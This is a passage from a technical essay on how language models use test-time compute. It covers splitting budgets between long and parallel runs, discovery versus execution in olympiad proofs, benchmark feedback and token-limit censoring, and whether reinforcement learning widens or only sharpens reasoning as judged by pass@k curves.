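| Both at once, response waits for both | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | −50 ms |
| Both at once, response follows the first to finish | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | +50 ms |

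In the serial process, the delays add up. When the checks run in parallel and the person waits for both, delaying B adds no time if A is already late, so the interaction *I* is negative. When one finished check is enough, a single delay does not slow the response because the other check still finishes on time, so *I* is positive. Townsend and colleagues proved that these signs also hold for independent parallel processes whose times vary from trial to trial. Limited capacity alone does not make a parallel process look serial here. If each check ran at half speed throughout and the person waited for both, *I* would still be negative, at −100 milliseconds.

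Sternberg had introduced an earlier version of this method in 1969, but he assumed that processing was serial and treated any interaction between two manipulations as a sign that both affected the same stage. Townsend's version lets researchers test whether processing is serial.

Both versions depend on selective influence, the assumption that each manipulation affects only its own subprocess. If a person becomes flustered when both items are hard to see and takes an extra 20 milliseconds, a serial process produces a positive interaction and looks parallel. A parallel process can also look serial. Suppose its two checks share a fixed capacity, and whichever is still running when the other finishes gets all of it. The four response times are then 200, 250, 250 and 300 milliseconds, the same pattern a serial process produces. Selective influence fails here because slowing A delays when B gets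 the extra capacity. When B is slowed, it finishes after 250 milliseconds if A is fast and 300 if A is slow.

The serial prediction of zero interaction also has a statistical weakness, because a small, noisy experiment will often miss an interaction that exists. Townsend noted that some studies reporting purely additive effects may have had too little data to detect an interaction.

Every method rests on assumptions of this kind, so Townsend recommended using several methods with different assumptions. Some measure accuracy instead of time. An experimenter can show five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A person who handles items serially has only about 40 milliseconds for each one in the first condition, and should make more mistakes. If accuracy is equally good in both conditions, the person must be handling the items together. Lower accuracy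 in the first condition is weaker evidence for serial processing, since limited capacity could also cause it. Two early experiments of this kind supported parallel processing. Evaluators can do something comparable with a language model by holding its total compute fixed and changing how the model uses it.

Using these methods, psychologists found different answers for different tasks and people. In pattern-matching experiments that Townsend describes, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel but complicated ones serially. Another factorial experiment tested memory search, the task that started the argument. Five people remembered two made-up words, and each word took longer to reject if it sounded like the test word. With a short delay before the test, four people's response times fitted serial processing and one person's fitted parallel. With a longer delay, three of those four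 switched to the parallel pattern. Averaging all five people's times would have suggested serial processing throughout.

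## Experiments that change how the compute is spent

An evaluator can adapt the psychologists' fixed-time experiments to a language model by dividing the same compute budget in different ways. For example, ten equal blocks of compute can go to one run of ten blocks, two separate runs of five, or ten runs of one. Each division counts as successful if any of its runs succeeds.

If every block is a fresh chance of success *q*, then *N* runs of *K* blocks all fail with probability

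$$\left[(1-q)^K\right]^N=(1-q)^{NK}$$

which depends only on the total, *NK*. This holds for each problem separately, so it also holds for the average over any mixture of easy and hard problems. Variation in difficulty lets independent sampling imitate many other mechanisms on an aggregate curve, but it cannot create a difference between two ways of splitting the same budget.

The table compares three solvers that all succeed 58% of the time in a single run of ten blocks. The first has about an 8.2% chance of succeeding in each block. The second works on the four-part task described earlier and keeps each part once a check has accepted it. The third has a 58% chance of succeeding in its first block, and if it fails there, it cannot succeed in later blocks.

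| How ten blocks are divided | Fresh chance in every block | Four checked parts | First block or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of ten | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Two runs of five | 58% | 25% | 82% |
| Five runs of two | 58% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Ten runs of one | 58% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A solver that accumulates progress does best when a run continues, while one that gets stuck does best when the compute is split among separate runs, as the backtracking programs that needed restarts did. Equal results are harder to interpret. WalkSAT is a search, but it would do about equally well either way on a hard puzzle because so little carries over from one stretch of a run to the next. Average benchmark scores could also be equal if continuing helped on some problems and hurt on others, so evaluators should compare the splits problem by problem.

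The blocks have to be long enough for a complete attempt. Otherwise the short runs never succeed, and continuing does better than they do even if the model only guesses.

Comparing finished answers by length cannot replace an experiment that controls length, because the model itself determined how long those answers were. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains of thought for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain was right more often than a random one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the longest was right less often. But a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, so these results do not show how stopping a given chain sooner or letting it continue would have affected the answer.

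### A task where long runs should win

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a task in which each step builds on earlier ones. The model gets a shuffled list of the links in two separate, identical networks and must say which of two end points connects to a given starting point. Each network is a row of junctions, with one short and one long route from each junction to the next. Some versions add dead ends.

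Suppose there are *d* such sections, with routes of length *l* and 2*l*, and a solver can look up only the neighbours of points it has already reached. A budget slightly above 2*ld* lookups is nearly always enough. A solver that picks routes at random needs about 1.5*ld* lookups on average. With a budget clearly below that, it must be lucky at an unusual number of junctions, and Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that its advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially with *d*. To be right two thirds of the time, a vote among such short runs needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with *d*.

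The proof assumes that a model writing a chain of thought explores the network in this step-by-step way. The paper supports this assumption with heuristic arguments and experiments. Another theorem in the paper doesn't need the assumption but relies on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. It covers only the extreme case, in which one chain whose length grows with the network is compared with many chains of fixed length.

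In the experiments, they trained small models to write different kinds of chain. One learned from shortest routes only, another from routes that might include a detour, and a third from full records of a search, dead ends included. On networks of depth five, the third model always found a valid route, while the second did so 11% of the time and the first never. The first model had about the same success rate as a random walker who happens to take the shortest route, which is

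$$\frac{1}{3\times 4^{\,d-1}}$$

or 1 in 768 at depth five. At that rate, it would take about 530 short runs to have an even chance of one success, and every further level of depth would multiply the number by four.

They also cut off the search-trained model's chains at various lengths and ran many in parallel. For any given total number of tokens, fewer and longer runs did better. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly, staying near chance until each chain had roughly a thousand tokens, however many chains voted. This threshold reflects more than accumulated progress, because the models spent many of those tokens describing their general approach before starting on the network. Once chains were long enough, extra runs became a better use of compute than extra length.

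The task shows that the experiment can detect accumulated progress where theory predicts it, but not how often real problems resemble the task. *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that longer chains help mainly when they add useful sequential computation, which length alone does not guarantee.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Mathematical proof is a more realistic case. Hasan and colleagues divide it into discovery, in which the model finds a workable strategy, and execution, in which it turns the strategy into a complete proof. Let *p*(*k*) be the chance that the model first finds a strategy in block *k*, and ε(*ℓ*) the chance that it completes the proof within *ℓ* blocks, counting the block of discovery. The chance of success within *K* blocks is then

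$$s(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k)\,\varepsilon(K-k+1)$$

This sum, called a convolution, runs over the possible times of discovery and weights each one by the chance that the remaining blocks are enough to finish.

Suppose a model that has not yet found a strategy has a 20% chance of finding one in each block. Once it has a strategy, it finishes within one block 50% of the time, within two blocks 80% of the time, and within three blocks always. It therefore succeeds in a single block 10% of the time. Three independent one-block attempts would give a 27% chance of at least one success, but one continuous three-block run has a chance of 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.128 × 0.5, or 39%, because some runs already have a strategy when the first block ends.

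If the model always finishes within the block in which it finds a strategy, the formula reduces to fresh chances and every way of splitting the compute does equally well. If execution can take longer and strategies are rare, a single long run is best. With the execution times above and a 0.1% chance of discovery per block, one run of eight blocks succeeds about 0.73% of the time and eight runs of one block about 0.40%. Both arrangements have nearly the same chance of finding a strategy, but the long run usually leaves more time to execute it. If the chance of successful execution instead stays at 50% however long the model works, separate runs do best, because a run that fails to execute its strategy never recovers.

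The curve of unaided success depends only on the total time a model takes to find the idea and write the proof, so it cannot separate the two stages. A model that needs luck to find the idea but then writes the proof immediately can have the same curve as one that finds the idea immediately but needs luck to write the proof. Splitting the budget would not distinguish them either. Giving both models the idea would distinguish them, because the first would then succeed immediately and the second would do no better than before.

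Hasan and colleagues therefore gave models a hint of at most 25 words, outlining the strategy of a proof that people had checked. With the hint, discovery is already done, so a run's success over time measures execution. Dividing the one-block success rate without the hint by the rate with it estimates discovery. In the example, 10% divided by 50% recovers the 20%.

### Forecasts for four models

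The experiment used 57 olympiad problems, 35 of them from competitions held in 2026. It left out geometry problems because models can turn them into algebra too long for people to check. Each total budget was eight blocks of 200,000 output tokens. Within a run, the model alternated between criticising its proof and revising it. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and in 48 of 50 cases a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with it on whether the proof counted as a solution.

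For each problem, the researchers ran 24 separate one-block attempts without a hint and three eight-block attempts with a hint. From these they predicted how many of 171 trials, three per problem, a model would solve without a hint if it spent the budget on one eight-block run or two four-block runs. They did not use the results of these longer runs without a hint to fit the predictions. The table gives the typical prediction error, measured in number of trials solved.

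| Model | One run: fresh chances | One run: discovery and execution | Two runs: fresh chances | Two runs: discovery and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.16 | 2.87 | 9.16 | 2.96 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.26 | 6.25 | 5.61 | 5.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.40 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.46 |

The assumption of fresh chances predicted GPT-5.5's results well, as it should if the model carries out an idea quickly. With the hint, GPT-5.5 solved 162 of 171 trials in the first block and only six more in the next seven. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 113 in the first block and had solved 153 by the eighth, so it often needed more time even when it had the idea.

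The discovery-and-execution figures come from a version of the model that smooths each problem's estimates using information from the other problems. Without smoothing, its error for Opus in one long run was 3.68. The fresh-chance model's error was 7.20 even with smoothing, so most of the improvement came from measuring execution. Comparing two groups of problems within Opus supports this. On the 29 problems where all three hinted runs succeeded in the first block, the fresh-chance model predicted well and the discovery-and-execution model did no better. On the other 28, the unsmoothed discovery-and-execution model reduced the error from 5.50 to 1.86.

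The fuller model's advantage is clear only for Opus. When Hasan and colleagues resampled the trials and combined both ways of spending the budget, the improvement for Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 could have been zero. For GPT-5.5, a smoothed fresh-chance model did better than the fuller one, with errors of 1.86 for one run and 3.03 for two. The fuller model predicts totals better than it predicts results on individual problems. Its typical error for Opus on a single problem was 0.86 runs out of six, compared with 0.93 for the fresh-chance model.

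### Continuing, restarting and the assumptions behind the forecast

The researchers also estimated whether one more block is better spent continuing an unfinished run or starting a new one. Their figures imply that, on average over seven checkpoints, continuing solved about 0.9 more trials than restarting for Opus and about 0.5 more for GPT-5.4, while restarting solved 0.9 more for GPT-5.5 and 9.2 more for Muse Spark. A rule that used the fitted model to choose for each problem solved an average of 1.50 fewer trials than making the better choice every time. Using a single choice for each model, picked with hindsight, solved 1.79 fewer.

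Muse Spark also did better when its budget was split into more runs, solving 93 trials with four runs of two blocks and 77 with two runs of four blocks. One likely reason is that it sometimes stopped with a flawed proof. The program let a model stop after ten rounds if it twice in a row found no gap in its proof, and 38 of Muse Spark's 171 unaided long runs ended this way without producing a valid proof. Opus had four such runs and GPT-5.5 had none. A stopped run cannot gain from further blocks, so some of the benefit of restarting comes from the model's failure to see its own errors.

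The forecast assumes that the model executes its strategy equally well no matter when it finds it. Hasan and colleagues tested this on runs that were still unsolved after three blocks. They continued each run for one more block, with or without the hint, and compared that block with the first block of a new run that had the hint from the start.

| Model | Unsolved runs | Continued without hint | Continued with hint | New run with hint |
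|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 3 solved | 20 solved | 20 solved |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 8 solved | 29 solved | 30 solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 3 solved | 11 solved | 11 solved |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 71 | 1 solved | 17 solved | 34 solved |

The assumption holds well for three of the models. For Muse Spark, a late hint helped half as much as an early one, possibly because its failed work interfered.

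Another assumption is that a model's performance with the hint measures how well it would carry out a strategy it had found itself. The researchers could not test this directly, but they replaced the hint with one based on a different valid proof. On 38 problems, Opus then solved 82 of 114 one-block trials instead of 88, and Muse Spark solved 66 instead of 58. Hints taken from the wrong problem gave no benefit, so the hint's content mattered, not just the extra text.

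The chance of discovery should also stay constant from block to block. Allowing it to fall hardly changed the fit for Opus and the GPT models, but for Muse Spark, the chance fell by a further 31% with each block in the best fit.

Muse Spark solved 27% of problems in the first block when that block was its whole budget, but about 35% when the run had two blocks. The prompt told the model its budget, which may have changed how it worked from the start, although nobody isolated this effect. As a result, the forecast for four runs of two blocks was 78.5 solved trials instead of 93. Selective influence, the assumption behind the psychologists' factorial experiments, can fail in the same way, since changing a run's length may also change what happens in its first block.

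### What Opus accumulated

For Opus, the results are good evidence that something useful carries over from one block to the next, but they do not show what process produces or uses it. Hasan and colleagues describe their model as a way to predict success, not as an account of internal reasoning.

Opus could be decomposing the proof, establishing one intermediate result after another. It could be searching through ways to complete the proof and keeping track of which ones failed. Or it could keep only the strategy and make a fresh attempt at the whole proof in each block. Fresh attempts would accumulate very little, but success with a hint would still rise over time. The rise from 113 to 153 solved trials is compatible with fresh attempts if some proofs are harder to write than others, and three hinted runs per problem are too few to rule them out.

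In the late-hint experiment, three blocks of unsuccessful work neither helped nor hurt Opus when it received a strategy, so whatever it had built up before then was of little use for the new strategy. A further experiment could start new runs from parts of an old run, giving some only the strategy and others the finished intermediate results as well. If the strategy alone worked as well as the full record, we would not need to suppose that the model had accumulated anything else.

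### Seven benchmarks and two kinds of feedback

The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 study shows how much the rules of a test can affect such comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks and added existing results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to twelve models. They allowed each run 5 million to 100 million tokens, usually far more than published tests do. In the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was right, or given its partial score on HealthBench. In the other, it was told only that the program had saved the answer.

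Another experiment compared one run that had the whole budget with ten runs that had a tenth of it each, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The table shows the gains from resubmission in percentage points over the first answer.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmission, no feedback | Gain with feedback | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
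| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |

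Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores kept rising for 12 or 13 submissions, most of them short attempts. A model told that its answer is wrong may use that information to look for a better idea, or it may simply rule out that answer and guess again. In either case, part of the rise in the curve depends on the verifier that the evaluator supplied.

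Even without feedback, the score counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. This change made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

Ten runs beat one at the largest budgets on all five benchmarks. This could be because long runs get stuck, but it could also be because ten runs used more of the same allowance. A program ended a run when another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended about two thirds. A single run that stops early leaves most of its allowance unused, while ten runs can use up to ten times as much compute. The large gains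 on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam may therefore partly reflect extra compute, so a test of accumulated progress needs to compare results by the number of tokens used.

At smaller budgets, one long run beat ten shorter ones on the three benchmarks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a set of files. The long run could have won because it built on its earlier progress, or because the shorter runs couldn't do the minimum amount of work that each task requires. McFadyen and colleagues note that splitting the budget helps only once each run has enough compute to make progress. Long runs also didn't always keep their full earlier text. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the program replaced earlier parts with a summary, so a run could lose results it had already found.

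On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from ten runs than older models did. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models benefit more from a long run. That is plausible, but higher scores also leave less room for improvement, and the FrontierMath results come from only twelve problems.

The same caution applies where the curves level off. Raising the token limit on SWE-Bench Pro from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points, while raising it from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath added 11.7. When a program ends most unsuccessful runs because they repeat themselves, a flat curve shows only that this procedure has stopped producing gains. Different instructions or another way of dividing the budget might still improve the score.

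### Runs that end at the token limit

A token limit creates a further problem because it stops some runs before they reach an answer. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, tried three times to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. In one attempt, it gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip and gave a wrong answer after 3,032. In the third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096.

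Most benchmarks would score a wrong answer and an unfinished attempt the same. But suppose 60% of a model's attempts are right, 10% are wrong and 30% are unfinished at the compute limit. Raising the limit could bring the score to anything between 60% and 90%, whereas it would change nothing if the other 40% had all ended in wrong answers. Excluding the unfinished attempts doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting score of 86% would cover only the attempts that finished within the limit.

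Jiang and colleagues use a method from medical statistics called competing risks, which treats a right answer and a wrong answer as two events that can each end an attempt. Each event has its own hazard rate among the attempts still running. If *S*(*u*) is the chance that an attempt is still unfinished after *u* tokens, and *h*₁(*u*) is the hazard rate of finishing with a right answer, the chance of a right answer within *t* tokens is

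$$F_1(t)=\int_0^t S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du$$

The same formula with the other hazard rate gives the chance of a wrong answer. An attempt that reaches the limit is still evidence that neither event had happened by then.

They fitted this model to ten attempts by each of ten language models at each of 1,400 competition mathematics questions, and tested its predictions on another 1,387. For every language model, the hazard rate of a right answer rose early and then fell. It rose because hardly any answer fits into the first hundred tokens. A version with constant hazard rates predicted that 8% of questions would have a right answer among ten attempts of 128 tokens, but the actual figure was 0.4%. It may therefore be reasonable to assume that each block of 200,000 tokens is a fresh chance at a right answer, but not that each single token is.

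The later fall could mean that long attempts have gone wrong, or only that the questions still unanswered are harder. Jiang and colleagues used a numerical summary of each question's text to account for differences between questions, but it did not capture all of them. With 512 tokens per attempt, they first predicted that ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 90% of questions, but the true figure was 51%. After they corrected the predicted success rates and allowed for further variation between questions, their prediction was 52%.

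Weaker models' failed attempts mostly ended in wrong answers, while those of several stronger models more often ran out of tokens. Gemma4-31B, the most accurate model, was an exception and rarely reached the token limit. An unfinished attempt can continue from where it stopped, but a model that has given a wrong answer has to reconsider it first. If an evaluator raises the limit so that attempts can continue, the stronger models' curves may rise more because more of their attempts were unfinished, even if all the models reason in the same way.

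### Longer runs than in training

How well a model continues may also depend on how long its runs were in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes gains within the amount of compute per task that a model used in training from gains beyond that amount, which it calls compute extrapolation. A model trained with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens extrapolates if it still improves at a million, but not if it stops improving at about 100,000.

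Tillman sets the boundary at *N*, the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent, so that a single very long training task does not change the classification. Two numbers describe the extrapolation beyond *N*. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which gains stop. The slope is the actual gain beyond *N* divided by the gain expected from the earlier curve. If a model scores 60% at *N* and 63% at ten times *N*, where the earlier curve would lead to 65%, the slope is 0.6.

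Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 did not extrapolate, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several competition problems, R1's accuracy rose with the length of its chain of thought, peaked and then fell, which would fit Tillman's claim about R1. But R1 chose those lengths itself, so accuracy could also have fallen because R1 wrote longer chains when an attempt was going badly.

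A model may stop improving beyond *N* because it was not trained on runs that long, even if it accumulates progress well in shorter ones. Restarting would then work better than continuing because each new run stays within the lengths the model was trained on. Outsiders do not know *N* for most commercial models, so they cannot tell whether the longest run in the olympiad experiment, at 1.6 million tokens, was within the model's training range or far beyond it.

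## Whether crossing pass@k curves show what reinforcement learning taught

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers. This training could teach the model new ways to solve problems, or only make it use its existing ways more often, which researchers call sharpening. The best-known argument for sharpening compares the pass@k curve of the base model, before RL, with the curve of the same model after RL.

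### The claim

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained with RL, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem from each. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Programming tasks and problems with pictures gave similar results.

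The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
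| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that the base model already contains all of the trained model's reasoning paths, and that RL makes the rewarded paths more likely while making the model unable to reach some others. Reinforce++, one of the six RL algorithms they compared, was an exception in their data. It produced a model that was still about half a point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems.

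### One crossing, several explanations

Pass@k curves can cross with only two problems, for example if training raises the success rate on problem A from 10% to 90% and lowers it on problem B from 5% to 0.1%.

| Attempts | A before | A after | B before | B after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 40% | 1% | 53% | 50% |
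| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 10% | over 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | 82% |

The curves cross at the tenth attempt. By then the base model usually solves A too, so the trained model has lost most of its large advantage on A, while its lower success rate on B has begun to affect the comparison.

The table does not show how the model solves A. The model may have used the same method before and after training, only more often. Or it may have dropped a clumsy method that worked 10% of the time and learned a better one that the base model never produces. Pass@k depends only on the success rates, so the two curves would be the same in either case. The curves would also cross if training enabled the model to solve five problems it could not solve before and made it unable to solve seven others that it could.

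Curves that don't cross are just as ambiguous. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model, meaning one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, stayed above its base model at every *k*, and they concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns. That is plausible, since the stronger model could have supplied them. But training that only doubled every small success rate, without adding new reasoning patterns, would also raise the whole curve.

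A formula for the gap between the two curves limits how often they can cross. If *F*(*p*) is the share of problems with a success rate of at most *p*, the trained model's lead at *k* attempts is

$$D(k)=k\int_0^1(1-p)^{k-1}\left[F_{\text{base}}(p)-F_{\text{trained}}(p)\right]dp$$

As with pass@k itself, low success rates count most when *k* is large. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) uses this formula to prove that the curves cross no more times than the difference in brackets changes sign.

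Liu also explains why a gain on some problems might cause a loss on others. The model chooses among strategies that each apply to many problems, and the probabilities of choosing them add up to one. If algebra solves nine problems and only case-by-case checking solves the tenth, training that favours algebra makes the model less likely to solve the tenth. The curves are certain to cross if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems and the hardest problems depend on strategies that do worse than average overall. Otherwise, they might not cross. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve performance on all the problems at once.

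Liu's model fixes the list of strategies and their success rates from the start, so training cannot create a strategy or improve one. Liu's conclusion that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is therefore largely an assumption of the model, though the explanation of how losses arise does not depend on it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model's lead at large *k* may come partly from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts.

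Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each chain of thought several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. When reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

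Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, it will be more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts, and training will favour it on average. Training can still reinforce a flawed habit that happens to produce right answers.

Lucky answers cannot account for every crossing. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. They also found crossings in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The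 two groups' results can both be right, because they studied different trained models and the AIME check covered very few problems. The automatic judge could also introduce error by rejecting sound but untidy solutions, which would penalise the base model because its answers are often badly formatted.

### Which crossings hold up

The crossings are less certain than they look in published plots. Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that all the points on a pass@k curve come from the same answers, so separate error bars at each *k* cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculated a band for *D*(*k*) that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time, and counts a crossing only if the band is entirely above zero at some *k* and entirely below zero at a larger *k*.

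Yang applied this test to nine public RL-trained models on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models, and the curves for all four visibly crossed between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of the nine passed, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it failed once Yang corrected for the number of tests. The other crossings could still be real. In simulations of one such comparison, the test for a loss detected a real loss only 21% of the time, and Yang estimates that reliable detection would have taken 8,000 problems.

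Token limits can also create or hide a crossing. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the small model DeepScaleR stayed ahead of its base model through 64 attempts. But 31% of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's. With 32,000 tokens, few answers from either model hit the limit, and the crossing passed the test.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set, with the 32,000-token limit and 128 attempts. In the table, a lost problem is one that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. A gained problem is the reverse. The number gained is calculated from Yang's other figures.

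| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

Only the two smaller models have crossings that pass the test. Chance contributes to both of the last two columns, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail 128 times in a row 37% of the time. But chance alone would not produce 33 losses and only 12 gains. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also sorted solutions into those a model kept, gained and lost, and found that RL could make existing successes more reliable while the model lost access to other correct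 solutions.

Training can make some hard problems easier and others harder. The base model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On the problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL lost, more than half of their answers were the same wrong answer. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some problems it persistently failed, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

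*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that training makes the model converge on wrong answers to borderline problems because it draws too few samples. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to continued training on problems that the model already solves. Such training has almost no room to improve coverage at large *k*, but it still makes the model's answers less varied.

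Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured the results directly on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. Four versions trained with RL fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model. A version trained on written solutions solved 24 more than the base model. The RL versions' losses are small next to their gains at one attempt, which were 23 percentage points for one of them.

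### Problems that the base model never solves

A stricter test of sharpening uses problems on which the base model's curve stays at zero. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, has an obvious difficulty with them. It makes a group of attempts at each problem, gives attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and adjusts the model in proportion to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

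where the bar marks the group's average reward and σ its spread. (In practice, developers add a tiny constant to σ so that it is never zero.) If every attempt fails, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 0.1% and groups of 16, that happens 98% of the time.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this problem by giving partial credit. They invented a programming language for sorting robots, so that no model could have seen its puzzles before. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training with ordinary GRPO made no progress. They then rewarded programs for each test case they passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then its success rate rose abruptly until it solved nearly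 all of them.

It is hard to call this sharpening in any useful sense, although 12,800 failures show only that the average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether a solution was "already in" the base model therefore depends on how many attempts we count.

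The outcome can also depend on how long training lasts. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but the player should switch to another tool after repeated failures. When the model rarely switched at the right moment, RL usually made switching rarer still. Whether the model learned to switch depended on how many groups were expected to contain a successful switch over the whole run. About 35 such groups gave an even chance of learning it, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. In one setting, no run succeeded on the normal budget, so a researcher who stopped there would have seen only sharpening, but 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much training.

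In 2025, the ProRL project argued similarly about larger models that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. According to Sun and colleagues, the longer training extended the model's abilities on puzzles that the base model did badly on. In Yang's results, the curves still crossed on competition mathematics after the same training, so longer training can widen coverage in one field but not in another.

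Other work from 2026 reports gains at large *k*, but under different conditions:

- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary RL changed it by −0.5. Their method also trained each model on a few solutions from a teacher, so some of the gain may come from distillation.
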